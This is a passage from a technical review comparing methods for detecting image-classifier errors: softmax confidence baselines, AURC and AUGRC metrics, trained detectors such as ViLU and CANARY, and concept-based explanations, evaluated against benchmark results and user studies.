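A comparison should test every detector on the same predictions from the same classifier. Some methods unavoidably change the classifier, so the comparison must also account for the change in accuracy. Jaeger and colleagues give the example of ConfidNet, an extra network that estimates the probability of the true class. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it had a higher AUROC than a version of MSP that averages 50 passes through the classifier, each with random parts switched off. But training with this random switching also made the classifier more accurate, and overall the averaged MSP left fewer errors undetected.

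Each method should also get the same labels. Developers can use labels to choose concepts, train the detector or set a threshold, but plain MSP needs them only for the threshold. If one method learns from 10,000 labelled images, a fair baseline is MSP on a classifier retrained with those images.

Comparisons should report accuracy alongside AUROC and FPR95, with an estimate of the chance variation in each figure. This variation can come from the training run or from the choice of test images. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) address both sources in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* by averaging over several training runs, usually five, and recomputing each measure on 500 random resamples of the test set.

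The comparison also requires enough numerical precision. Rounding can turn a top probability very close to 1 into exactly 1, so that many confident predictions tie. Jaeger and colleagues measured this effect for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. Rounding affected 82% of the images with the usual 32-bit numbers, and MSP's AUROC was 85.9%, compared with 94.9% with 64-bit numbers. A new score that beat the 32-bit result by five points would still be worse than MSP computed with 64-bit numbers.

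CLIP's top probability probably rounds to 1 less often. In 32-bit arithmetic, this happens only when the top logit leads the others by about 17. CLIP multiplies its similarities by 100 to get logits, so the similarity gap has to be about 0.17. In 16-bit arithmetic, which is often used to save memory, a gap of about 0.08 is enough.

### Risk–coverage curves and AUGRC

A risk–coverage curve plots the error rate among accepted predictions against the share accepted. The six predictions from the first section, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right, right and wrong. As the system accepts the first one, the first two, and so on up to all six, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/3. Their average, 0.186, is the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), the measure that Jaeger and colleagues recommended.

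Two years later, Traub and colleagues (Jaeger among them) found a flaw in AURC. An error at the very top of the ranking makes the error rate 100% when the system accepts one prediction and 50% when it accepts two, so it dominates the average. Their alternative divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all images, accepted or not. On the six predictions this gives 0, 0, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 2/6. The area under this curve is AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve. It depends only on accuracy and AUROC:

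$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC}) \cdot \text{acc} \cdot (1 - \text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{acc})^2$$

With an accuracy of 4/6 and an AUROC of 75%, this ranking has an area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) of 0.111. Lower is better for both the AUGRC and the area under the ordinary risk-coverage curve (AURC). The table compares this ranking with three others that also contain four right and two wrong predictions.

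| Order, most confident first | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong | 75% | 0.186 | 0.111 |
| right, right, wrong, wrong, right, right | 50% | 0.261 | 0.167 |
| wrong, right, right, right, right, wrong | 50% | 0.436 | 0.167 |
| right, wrong, wrong, right, right, right | 25% | 0.400 | 0.222 |

The last ranking has a better AURC than the one above it, even though its AUROC is only half as high and its AUGRC is worse.

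This also happens with real data. On CIFAR-10, one score had a better AURC than a rival with higher accuracy and better ranking, because a few of the rival's 446 errors had very high confidence. Those images were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Across 13 scores, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of six datasets. Giving extra weight to confident errors such as the ship's may be reasonable when evaluating concept-based detectors, which exist largely to catch them. But AURC gives the same weight to mistakes in the test labels, so anyone who uses it for that purpose should look at the most confident errors first.

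AUGRC is practical for readers because they can compute it from published accuracies and AUROCs. For Nguyen and colleagues' EuroSAT results with ViT-B/32, it is 0.231 for zero-shot CLIP with MSP, 0.198 for DescCLIP with MSP and 0.181 for ORCA-R. With its own accuracy but zero-shot CLIP's AUROC, ORCA-R would still have an AUGRC of 0.184, so nearly all of its advantage over zero-shot CLIP comes from higher accuracy. Slightly more than half of its improvement over DescCLIP comes from higher AUROC. On ImageNet, DescCLIP and ORCA-R both score 0.112.

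### What benchmarks found about MSP

Jaeger and colleagues ran the first broad comparison of scores from the separate fields of misclassification detection, OOD detection and selective classification. They used six datasets and several kinds of change in the test images, including artificial damage, unseen varieties of known classes and entirely new classes. No published method beat MSP across this range. The AURC figures for a vision transformer illustrate this with an OOD detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes.

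| Test images | MSP | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (photographs from wildlife cameras) | 0.086 | 0.188 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| CIFAR-100, varieties missing from training | 0.070 | 0.158 |
| CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 images as new classes | 0.238 | 0.219 |
| House-number digits, with some digits missing from training | 0.147 | 0.124 |

The distance helps when the test contains new classes and does worse otherwise, sometimes by a factor of two. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) similarly found that no advanced score consistently beat the softmax baseline across datasets of medical images ranging from 28×28 to 512×512 pixels.

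Newer results mostly agree. *ShiftGuard* (2026) tested a ten-class classifier and found that MSP and entropy ranked its predictions almost identically, with a rank correlation that rounds to 1.000. Adding a feature distance to them made error detection worse, though this was a single run. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested whether a classifier's label stays the same after small changes to the image, such as slight rotation, blur or JPEG compression. Across 201 evaluations, their consistency score was worse than MSP at detecting errors on clean images in every model family. For convolutional networks with frozen weights, its AUROC was 5.7 points lower and it needed 8 to 15 times the computation.

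In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) improved on MSP by adding a carefully chosen feature distance to it. Their analysis helps explain why so many other attempts failed.

### Why a simple score is hard to beat, and where it fails

Many alternative scores measure something that MSP already contains. Kalita and Singh prove this in part for perturbation consistency. Let the margin $\gamma$ be the gap between the two largest logits, and let $\Delta$ be the change in the logits when someone perturbs the image. For the label to change, a rival class has to gain at least $\gamma$ on the winner, which is possible only if

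$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\, \lVert \Delta \rVert$$

In the running example with logits of 1.95, 0.69 and 0, the margin is 1.26, so the logits have to move by at least 0.89 before the label can change. Images with small margins therefore change labels easily, but they also tend to have a low MSP. Consistency can add information only if wrong predictions have larger logit changes than right ones with the same margin. Kalita and Singh tested this and found that, at a fixed margin, the size of the change predicted errors with an AUROC of 51.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

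Shin and Kim found the same kind of overlap in feature distances. When they used the distance alone, comparing an image's features with those of its predicted class instead of the whole training set raised AUROC by 5.6 points. The advantage shrank to about 0.2 points after they combined the distance with MSP, because the classifier's last layer had already extracted most of the information that separates the classes.

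Concept scores, too, should be tested for whether they add information to maximum softmax probability (MSP), because concept similarities may repeat what class-name similarities from the same CLIP model already contain. One test is to group predictions by MSP and check whether the concept score still separates correct from incorrect predictions within each group. Another is to combine the concept score with MSP and see whether AUROC rises. A concept score that performs worse than MSP alone could still be useful if it adds information.

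Some of the remaining error is also unavoidable, whatever score is used. If an image is so blurred that 60% of such images show a dog and 40% a cat, the best label is "dog" and the best confidence is 0.6. No score can separate the cats from the dogs among these images. Rabanser divides the gap between a real selective classifier and an ideal one into five sources of error, including this kind of ambiguity.

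MSP does have real gaps. It reduces all of an image's features to one number, so different feature vectors can have the same MSP. In the vision transformer ViT-B/16, each image has 768 features, and for small changes MSP responds to only one direction out of 768. Shin and Kim are careful to call this a necessary condition, because most of the other directions may have nothing to do with errors. Their detector, CANARY, looks for the useful part in five steps:

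1. It takes the features of correctly classified training images and finds the 512 directions in which they vary most.
2. For a new image, it removes those directions and keeps what is left, called the residual.
3. It measures the distance from this residual to its 100th nearest neighbour among the training residuals of the predicted class.
4. It converts both the distance and MSP into percentiles among correctly classified validation images.
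5. It adds the logarithms of the two percentiles, with a weight tuned on the validation set.

By AUROC, CANARY matched or improved on MSP in 379 of 385 combinations of classifier and image shift, and its worst loss was 0.02 points. The gains can be very small, such as 0.42 and 0.08 points for two ViT-B/16 classifiers that differed only in their fine-tuning. The larger of these two gains came where MSP was weaker. Gains were largest on natural changes, such as the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R and the difficult photographs in ImageNet-A. When Shin and Kim replaced CANARY's first two steps with a sparse autoencoder, the results were about two points worse. They explain that the autoencoder activates different features for different images of a class, which blurs distances within the class. Other detectors that use distances between sparse features may have the same problem.

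MSP can also fail badly when an attacker raises the classifier's confidence. Kalita and Singh used attacks that changed each pixel by at most 2 out of 255. MSP distinguished clean images from attacked ones with an AUROC of 37%, meaning the attacked images tended to have higher confidence, while consistency reached 83%. Consistency also beat the margin on images with added noise, but that gain did not carry over to kinds of damage missing from the detector's training. An attacker who knows about the consistency check can evade it too, though far fewer attacks then succeed.

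Confident errors may also come from a difference in class proportions between the training and test sets. On a set of retinal scans, many wrong predictions did not change under any perturbation. Correcting for the difference in class proportions removed about 40% of the gap between consistency and accuracy. Such a difference is easy to overlook because each image looks normal on its own.

### Learning CLIP's errors without naming concepts

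*ViLU* provides the best available evidence on whether detectors of CLIP's errors benefit more from concepts or from training. Its detector learns from labelled errors but never names an attribute. It receives three vectors: CLIP's image vector $z_v$, the text vector of the predicted class, and a mixture of the text vectors $z_{t_1}, \dots, z_{t_K}$ of all $K$ classes. The mixture is

$$z_t^{\alpha} = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \alpha_j W_V z_{t_j}, \qquad \alpha = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{(W_Q z_v)^\top (W_K Z_t)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

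where $Z_t$ holds all the class text vectors, $d$ is their length, and $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices. The weights $\alpha_j$ allow the mixture to emphasise classes that are plausible for this image. A four-layer network then turns the three vectors into a probability that CLIP's label is wrong. During training, errors count more when they are rare. If CLIP is right on 90% of a batch, each error weighs 2.3 times as much as a correct prediction.

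The main baseline, maximum concept matching (MCM), is here the maximum softmax probability (MSP) computed from CLIP's similarities to class names. Another baseline, the image-only detector, predicts CLIP's loss from the image vector. BayesVLM estimates how uncertain a vision-language model's weights are and carries this uncertainty through to the similarities, without learning from errors. The table gives AUROC and then FPR95, in percent, for CLIP ViT-B/32.

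| Dataset | MCM | Image-only detector | BayesVLM | ViLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.9 / 52.1 | 96.6 / 21.2 | 92.6 / 44.9 | 98.3 / 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.7 / 67.3 | 80.3 / 68.5 | 87.0 / 60.3 | 91.5 / 35.4 |
| Flowers | 86.6 / 68.0 | 90.5 / 38.3 | 87.3 / 62.4 | 98.7 / 5.1 |
| Food | 86.4 / 63.3 | 82.7 / 69.9 | 87.8 / 60.3 | 94.8 / 28.5 |
| ImageNet | 80.8 / 71.3 | 78.7 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 70.3 | 89.5 / 47.4 |

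Averaged over all 13 datasets, FPR95 is 70.6% for MCM, 65.1% for BayesVLM, 57.4% for the image-only detector and 29.9% for ViLU. DOCTOR and entropy have slightly lower average AUROCs than MCM. On ImageNet with the same version of CLIP, ViLU lowers FPR95 by 24 points, whereas ORCA, which uses concepts, lowers it by at most four.

Adding the predicted class improves ViLU's failure detection the most. On ImageNet, the image vector alone gives an AUROC of 78.7%, adding the text vector of the predicted class raises it to 88.8%, and adding the mixture raises it to 89.5%. ViLU may be comparing the image with the label in a subtle way, or it may have learned which labels are often wrong. For example, CLIP often calls a container ship an "ocean liner", so that label is suspect whatever the image shows. Testing a detector that received only MSP and the predicted class would separate the two explanations,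 but every version in the ablation includes the image vector.

ViLU also had the advantage of training on each dataset's own labelled images for its main results. Those labels could instead train a new classifier on CLIP's image vectors. On EuroSAT, where CLIP classifies only 35.8% of images correctly, that would make more sense than detecting CLIP's errors. ViLU doesn't need many labels, though. On ImageNet, it outperformed MCM with 2.5% of the training data, about 32 images per class.

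Training ViLU on other data shows how much its lead depends on these labels. The next table averages FPR95 over 12 of the datasets, excluding ImageNet.

| Detector | Training data | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | None | 70.5% |
| ViLU | CC12M, about 12 million captioned web images | 68.6% |
| ViLU | All 12 training sets together, with class names as captions | 63.1% |
| ViLU | Each dataset's own training set | About 28% |

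Without labels from the target dataset, nearly all of the lead disappears. *ViLU* claims that the version trained on CC12M beats MCM on all 12 datasets, but in the paper's own results that version does worse on four, even though it receives the MCM score as an extra input. On Stanford Cars, its FPR95 is 84.1%, compared with 73.4% for MCM.

The mixed training set is the most instructive case because it contains the same images as the separate ones. On the mixed set, ViLU learned from CLIP's choices among captions in random batches, so a picture of a car would often have had captions about flowers and food as its alternatives. Its training therefore included fewer of the errors that CLIP makes when choosing among 196 models of car. ViLU seems to need examples of the exact confusions it must detect.

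Moving from ImageNet to a different kind of image had a similar effect. ViLU still outperformed MCM on ImageNet-V2, a new collection of similar photographs (FPR95 of 54.8% against 71.7%). On drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, it was slightly worse than MCM (73.1% against 70.9%), but adding five labelled drawings per class reduced its FPR95 to 54.4%.

Most of the gain therefore comes from training on relevant errors, and a detector can achieve it without named concepts. These results don't show whether concepts would help a trained detector. Training the same network on similarities to attribute texts, with the same labelled errors, would show whether named concepts improve detection or at least do little harm to it.

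### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

In these benchmarks, OOD detectors did well on new classes but poorly on most other errors, because unfamiliar images and wrong predictions only partly overlap. Jaeger and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary classifier with only two classes, ape and bear. The examples below follow theirs.

| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
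| Familiar input | An ape of a known species, labelled "ape". Both detectors should accept it. | A bear much like those in training, labelled "ape". Only the failure detector should flag it. |
| Unfamiliar input | An ape of a species missing from training, labelled "ape". Only the OOD detector should flag it. | A meerkat, labelled "bear". Both detectors should flag it. |

Suppose a classifier is tested on 1,000 images and gets 40 of the 800 familiar images and 80 of the 200 unfamiliar ones wrong. A perfect OOD detector would flag all 200 unfamiliar images, catching the 80 errors among them but missing the 40 errors on familiar images. It would also reject 120 correct predictions, and its AUROC as a failure detector would be only 77%.

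OOD detection looks much more useful when every unfamiliar image belongs to a new class, because the classifier then gets all of them wrong. Many OOD benchmarks test only for new classes, and they reward a detector for accepting familiar images even when the classifier mislabels them. Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommend that tests for new classes leave out familiar images that the classifier mislabels. For other kinds of change, they point out that which images count as unfamiliar is a matter of opinion. It is usually much clearer whether the classifier's label is wrong.

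### Maximum concept matching and attributes

The concepts in "maximum concept matching" (MCM) are the class names, so the name can mislead readers looking for concept-based detectors. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines the score as the top softmax probability at a temperature $\tau$, which is ODIN's formula without the pixel changes. Applied to CLIP's similarities with $\tau = 0.01$, it is the same as CLIP's usual maximum softmax probability (MSP). MCM usually separates familiar from unfamiliar images better than the simpler MaxLogit score, which uses the largest similarity and ignores the other classes. This is presumably because CLIP's similarities are more informative relative to each other than on their own.

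The temperature can change which prediction looks safer. Here are two invented images with three classes each:

| Similarities to the class names | MCM, $\tau = 0.01$ | MCM, $\tau = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28, 0.25, 0.10 | 0.953 | 0.356 |
| 0.28, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.999 | 0.351 |

The first image's label has a close rival, so it is more likely to be wrong. The image gets the lower score at a temperature of 0.01 but the higher score at a temperature of 1. A high temperature may therefore suit OOD detection, which tests whether any class fits, and still be a poor choice for detecting wrong labels. A paper that uses MCM as a baseline for failure detection should report the temperature $\tau$.

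MCM becomes DescCLIP with MSP if it uses the average similarity to each class's attributes instead of the similarity to the class's name. Such an OOD detector would flag an image when no class's attributes fit it clearly better than the others. A zebra shown to a classifier that knows only horses and cows might match "hooves" and "mane" and still be accepted as a horse, unless the list also contains something that horses lack, such as "stripes". The sparse-autoencoder detectors of Oh and colleagues and of Karmacharya and colleagues make a similar check with learned features instead of written attributes.

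### Explaining an OOD detector by concepts

Concepts can also explain a detector that doesn't use them. *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to existing OOD detectors, including the energy score. The method learns a small number of directions in the classifier's feature space, each meant to correspond to a concept. It reduces an image's features to scores along these directions, and a second network rebuilds the features from the scores. The classifier and the OOD detector then run on the rebuilt features.

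Detection completeness measures how much of the detector's performance survives:

$$\eta = \frac{\text{AUROC with rebuilt features} - 0.5}{\text{AUROC with original features} - 0.5}$$

If the detector's AUROC is 90% with the original features and 86% with the rebuilt ones, completeness is (0.86 − 0.50)/(0.90 − 0.50), or 0.90. A value near 1 means that the concept scores retain nearly all the information the detector needs to match its original performance. The detector can still flag different images with the rebuilt features, even if its AUROC is unchanged. Completeness also doesn't measure whether people can recognise the concepts, because the rebuilding network could recover the features from meaningless directions.

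Concept separability measures how far apart the concept scores are for images that the detector accepts and images that it flags. It uses the detector's decisions, right or wrong, so it can also help explain false alarms. In an example from Choi and colleagues, a classifier labels several images "dolphin", and the most important concepts for the detector look like dolphin skin and the wavy surface of the sea. The detector accepts images whose concept scores resemble the average for familiar dolphins and flags those that differ. Because water is part of the evidence for accepting a dolphin, a person might reasonably worry that the detector would flag a dolphin photographed out of the water.

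They found that concepts learned to explain the classifier could not simply be reused to explain the OOD detector, while concepts learned with their own objective worked for both. For failure detection, this suggests that concepts sufficient to predict the class may leave out evidence needed to detect an error, such as the road beside the ship. One could adapt completeness to failure detection by using the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect predictions. If MSP had an AUROC of 81% with the original features and 70% with the rebuilt ones, subtracting the chance level of 50% from each would give a completeness of 0.20/0.31, or about 0.65. The concepts would then miss a good part of the evidence in MSP.

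### Comparisons of all three kinds, and newer models

The comparison of DECIDER with its baselines comes closest to testing concept-based, confidence-based and OOD detectors on the same errors. All the detectors were tested on the same classifier, and the baselines included the energy score from OOD research. But the test included no feature distance such as Mahalanobis, and only DECIDER received extra training on labelled images. ORCA was also compared with ODIN, but not on the same labels. The benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues has the fairest rules and the widest range of scores, but it includes no concept-based detector. Adding one would be fairly easy, since their code is public and a concept score can use any classifier's label as input.

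Evidence on models newer than CLIP is also thin. Researchers have tried both FailSAE and ViLU on SigLIP, which is newer. For ImageNet, ViLU's results are:

| Model | MCM, AUROC / FPR95 | ViLU, AUROC / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 81.0 / 73.0 | 90.3 / 44.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 82.9 / 68.9 | 91.2 / 39.2 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 84.2 / 65.8 | 90.7 / 44.4 |
| SigLIP ViT-L/16 | 86.8 / 64.1 | 91.3 / 41.4 |

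Replacing CLIP ViT-B/16 with the SigLIP model of the same size raises the AUROC of plain MCM by 3.2 points. The two models make different errors, so the gain doesn't come purely from better ranking. It is still larger than ORCA's gain over MSP on ImageNet, and a builder who can choose the model should probably try a better one before adding concepts. ViLU's lead over MCM is also smaller with SigLIP, at 6.5 points of AUROC compared with 9.3 for CLIP ViT-B/16.

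Sarkar and colleagues used models such as CLIP and SigLIP to check the predictions of other vision-language models, including much larger ones. Their method finds the captioned images most similar to the new image and averages the text vectors of their captions. It then measures how well this average fits the predicted label compared with alternative labels. They report that this worked better than plain CLIP similarity for fine-grained classification, without training or labelled errors. The captions come from real images and supply some of the evidence that written attributes would otherwise provide.

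## What the flagged concepts tell a person

In most of these comparisons, concepts add little to detection accuracy, so much of the case for using them is that they can explain failures. ORCA and DECIDER are both meant to give a reason for the failure as well as a flag. A reviewer who sees "four wheels" next to a flagged image could take it to mean that the image shows four wheels, that the classifier relied on them, or that they led it to the wrong label, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

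### Presence, use and cause

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Test on the ship by the road |
|---|---|---|
| The attribute is in the image | A person or an annotation confirms it | Look for wheels |
| The classifier used it | The output changes when someone alters only that attribute | Erase the road and see whether the probability of "automobile" falls |
| It caused the error | The same change makes the label right, and similar changes elsewhere do not | Erase the road, then an equal area of sky, and compare the labels |

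An attribute can be present and used without causing the error. The classifier may respond to "metallic" in the ship, but metal is evidence for both a ship and a car, so removing it might lower both probabilities and leave the label wrong. The comparison with the sky matters because any edit makes a photograph look unusual, and that alone can change a label. Showing that roads cause errors in general would require repeating the test on many images, ideally including ships that the classifier labels correctly until a road is added.

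### ORCA's ships

The claim that "four wheels" is present in the image of the ship by the road is false, since a ship has no wheels. CLIP matched the concept anyway, as it often misjudges single attributes.

ORCA computes its label from the ranking of concepts, so it is true in a narrow sense that it used the automobile concepts to reach the label "automobile". However, the ranking explains only ORCA's own label. It does not explain how the standard model, which worked from class names, made the same mistake with high confidence. The ranking also does not show which part of the image raised the similarity to "four wheels".

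Nguyen and colleagues attribute the error to the road, which is plausible. But the concepts they cite describe vehicles, not the road, so they inferred the cause by looking at the picture. They did not remove the road to see whether the label changed.

Their other example is a sailboat seen from a distance, for which the top concepts belong to airplanes and birds. They conclude that the sky-like background and the boat's resemblance to an airplane misled the model. The list of concepts fits both of these causes, so it can't separate them. Replacing the water with a harbour would test the first, and putting a ship of another shape on the same water would test the second. Two selected images are also not enough to estimate how often such readings are correct.

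*Show and Tell* (2025) comes closer to testing what caused an error. It describes a concept bottleneck model that records where in the image it detects each concept. The model labelled a traffic light "parking meter" and had detected mainly sign-related concepts in the region of the lights. To correct the error, the researchers edited the values of "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" in that region only. The edit acts on the model that made the mistake, so a corrected label would be evidence that the original values contributed to it. Raising concepts that belong to the true class pushes almost any image towards that class, so the evidence would be stronger with a control, such as editing two unrelated concepts by the same amount.

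### DECIDER's fitted weights

DECIDER explains a failure by changing its second model, PIM, until PIM makes the same mistake as the classifier. Every attribute of every class gets a weight, and all the weights start out equal. If $p$ holds the classifier's probabilities and $q(w)$ holds PIM's probabilities under the weights $w$, the procedure adjusts $w$ to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

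$$\min_w \; \sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \log \frac{p_c}{q_c(w)}$$

The sum is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Subramanyam and colleagues take a lowered weight as a sign that the classifier may have neglected that attribute. In one example, the classifier labels a cat "dog" and PIM labels it correctly. The fit lowers the weight of "thin whiskers", so they conclude the classifier did not focus enough on the whiskers. In another example, the classifier gets a person's hair colour wrong, and the fit lowers the weights of "browning tresses" and "red highlights".

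Different weights can reproduce the same output, though. Suppose PIM finds these similarities in the cat photograph and, as in the version used for explanations, scores each class by its best match (the numbers are invented):

| | Thin whiskers | Pointy ears | Snout | Wagging tail | Cat score | Dog score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Both cat attributes × 2/3 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
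| Snout × 1.4 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

"Dog" leads by 0.05 in both of the last two rows, and the softmax depends only on that lead, so PIM's probabilities are identical. Yet one row suggests that the classifier did not use the whiskers and ears, while the other suggests that it relied too heavily on the snout. Both sets of weights fit because two classes leave only one free probability to match, while each attribute has its own weight. Fitting one set of weights to a whole batch of images would narrow the range of possible weights.

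Even a unique solution would describe PIM, not the classifier. Suppose the classifier labels any animal on a lawn "dog". Lowering the weight of "thin whiskers" could make PIM give this photograph the same label, although the classifier's mistake has nothing to do with whiskers. The lawn could never appear in the explanation, because DECIDER's lists contain only attributes meant to define the classes. This is a serious limitation on Waterbirds, where the fit can lower the weight of a bird's feet or beak, but the explanation cannot include the water behind the bird.

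Blurring the whiskers in photographs that the classifier correctly labels "cat" would directly test whether it neglects whiskers. If PIM's probability of "cat" fell sharply and the classifier's hardly changed, that would support the claim. In their main text, Subramanyam and colleagues give only selected examples.

### Concepts behind high uncertainty

Roberts, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Conceptualizing Uncertainty*, look for concepts that explain why a classifier is unsure, instead of why it chose a label. Their method has four steps:

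1. It runs the classifier several times with random parts switched off, averages the probabilities and computes their entropy.
2. It fits two bell curves to the entropies of all the images. An image counts as uncertain if it more probably belongs to the curve with the higher mean.
3. It cuts the images into patches and collects the network's activations for them in a matrix $A$. It then finds matrices without negative entries such that $A \approx WV^\top$. The columns of $V$ are the concepts, and $W$ holds the strength of each concept in each patch. Certain and uncertain images get separate sets of concepts.
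4. It varies the strengths at random and measures how much each concept contributes to the changes in the uncertainty.

In one example, a dog-breed classifier labels a white wolf "Samoyed". The concepts behind the label look like a Samoyed's ears, face and legs, while those behind the uncertainty look like a wolf's head, fur and legs. The concepts are unnamed sets of image patches, so a person has to decide what they show, as with sparse autoencoder features.

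The fourth step tests the effect of changing activations, so it gives better evidence that the classifier uses a concept than a list of similarities does. However, it is little help with confident errors. If the classifier labels the ship a car with high confidence, the image will probably be in the certain group, and there is no uncertainty to explain.

Roberts and colleagues tested the concepts by using them to reject images. They did 20 runs with a ResNet-50 classifier, each on 1,000 images, 40% of them out-of-distribution. One strategy rejected images by their strongest concept alone, starting with the concepts most important for uncertainty. This worked better than rejecting by uncertainty alone at medium rejection rates, but worse at high ones. Combining concepts with uncertainty gave the highest accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over all rejection rates, and the improvement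 over entropy was statistically significant ($p < 10^{-6}$).

The description of the combination is puzzling. The method gives the uncertainty a weight of +1 if the strongest concept comes from the uncertain set and −1 otherwise, then rejects the images with the highest values first. If this means multiplication, the most uncertain images among those weighted −1 are rejected last. Adding the numbers would make more sense.

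Much of the improvement came from rejecting unfamiliar images. Once the system had rejected about 20% of images, both concept strategies removed more of the out-of-distribution ones than entropy did. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the concepts help with wrong labels on familiar images. The baselines were three uncertainty measures and did not include MSP.

Another experiment tested discarding images ruined by noise or blur while keeping images of new classes, which could be useful for retraining. Uncertainty alone is poorly suited to this because it is high for both. Averaged over six kinds of damage, filtering by the strength of noise-related concepts scored 88.4%, filtering by the importance scores from the fourth step scored 86.1%, and filtering by entropy scored 79.9%. Roberts and colleagues suspect that changing one concept in an already very uncertain image barely affects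 the uncertainty, so the importance scores are too weak to be of much use there.

In practice, a person would pick out the concepts that represent noise. The experiment instead used a logistic regression trained on image patches to recognise noise. The result shows that the concepts separate noise from novelty, but not that people would recognise which concepts represent noise. Roberts and colleagues also note that the method may miss causes of failure in single pixels, and that they tried only one patch size.

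One experiment on text went some way towards testing whether a concept caused a model's predictions. In a language model that guessed occupations from biographies, one concept behind uncertain "physician" predictions highlighted female pronouns, among other words. Removing the concept changed some predictions, notably for professors and chiropractors whom the model had wrongly labelled as physicians. The model evidently used the concept, but it is less certain that the concept represents gender, since its correlation with the gender labels was only 0.3.

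### Tests with planted errors

To support a claim that explanations are useful, we need to check them against the true reason for an error, which nobody knows with an ordinary classifier. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, solved this by planting the reason. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, then added the same signal to new images and counted how often the prediction switched to that class. They classed a model as defective if this happened more than 85% of the time and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time.

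The images were hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The concept method was TCAV, which learns a direction in the network's activations from example images of a concept and measures how strongly the prediction of a class depends on that direction. TCAV revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers included them as concepts, but it did not reliably reveal the blur even when the blur was included. When the planted signal was not among the concepts tested, the scores of the other concepts did not differ significantly between defective and normal models.

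Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some participants got a warning about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Defective model, warning |
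|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap of important pixels | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both the concepts and the warning tended to reject the defective model. Without the warning, concepts lowered the median from 4 to 3, a useful drop, but a heatmap had the same effect. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion and argues that some explanations can reveal unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a score for comparing explanation methods, but a good score would not show whether people notice the problem.

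An explanation also depends on the images used to produce it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained the same scene classifier with two collections of concept-labelled images. For hockey arenas, one collection gave "grandstand", "goal", "ice-rink" and "scoreboard" as the top concepts, and the other gave "plaything" and "road". With TCAV, the directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1 between the two collections, even though both sets of directions recognised their concepts well. A builder should therefore use images similar to the classifier's training images, and check whether the explanation holds with a different collection.

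Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that many concepts are harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. One method explained "bathroom" by "toilet", "shower", "countertop", "bathtub" and "screen door", but a simple model on top of a standard network recognised each of these less well than it recognised bathrooms. If a network detects bathrooms more reliably than toilets, it probably does not detect bathrooms mainly by finding toilets. Comparing the two accuracies is an easy check on the claim that a network uses a concept, though passing the check does not prove that it does.

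### How many concepts people can use

Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 online participants to mark which concepts were in an image and then guess the classifier's prediction from four options.

| Explanation | Concepts in the image that people found | Median time per image | Predictions guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
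| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| 10 example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Longer lists of concepts take more time without helping people predict the classifier's output, and even eight concepts were only slightly better than example images. Participants' results varied widely, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points. The 25 concepts per class that ORCA uses for ImageNet would be a lot to check, so a reviewer should probably see only the first few. The study used only images on which the explanation and the classifier agreed, so it doesn't show whether concepts help people catch errors.

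### Whether people catch more errors

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly in two studies. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other, 342 people tried to tell two species of sparrow apart. Each person saw ten items, and the model was wrong on two of them. Participants either worked without the model, saw only its label, saw the label with six concepts, or saw both and could edit the concepts and watch the label change. Participants weren't told whether their answers were right.

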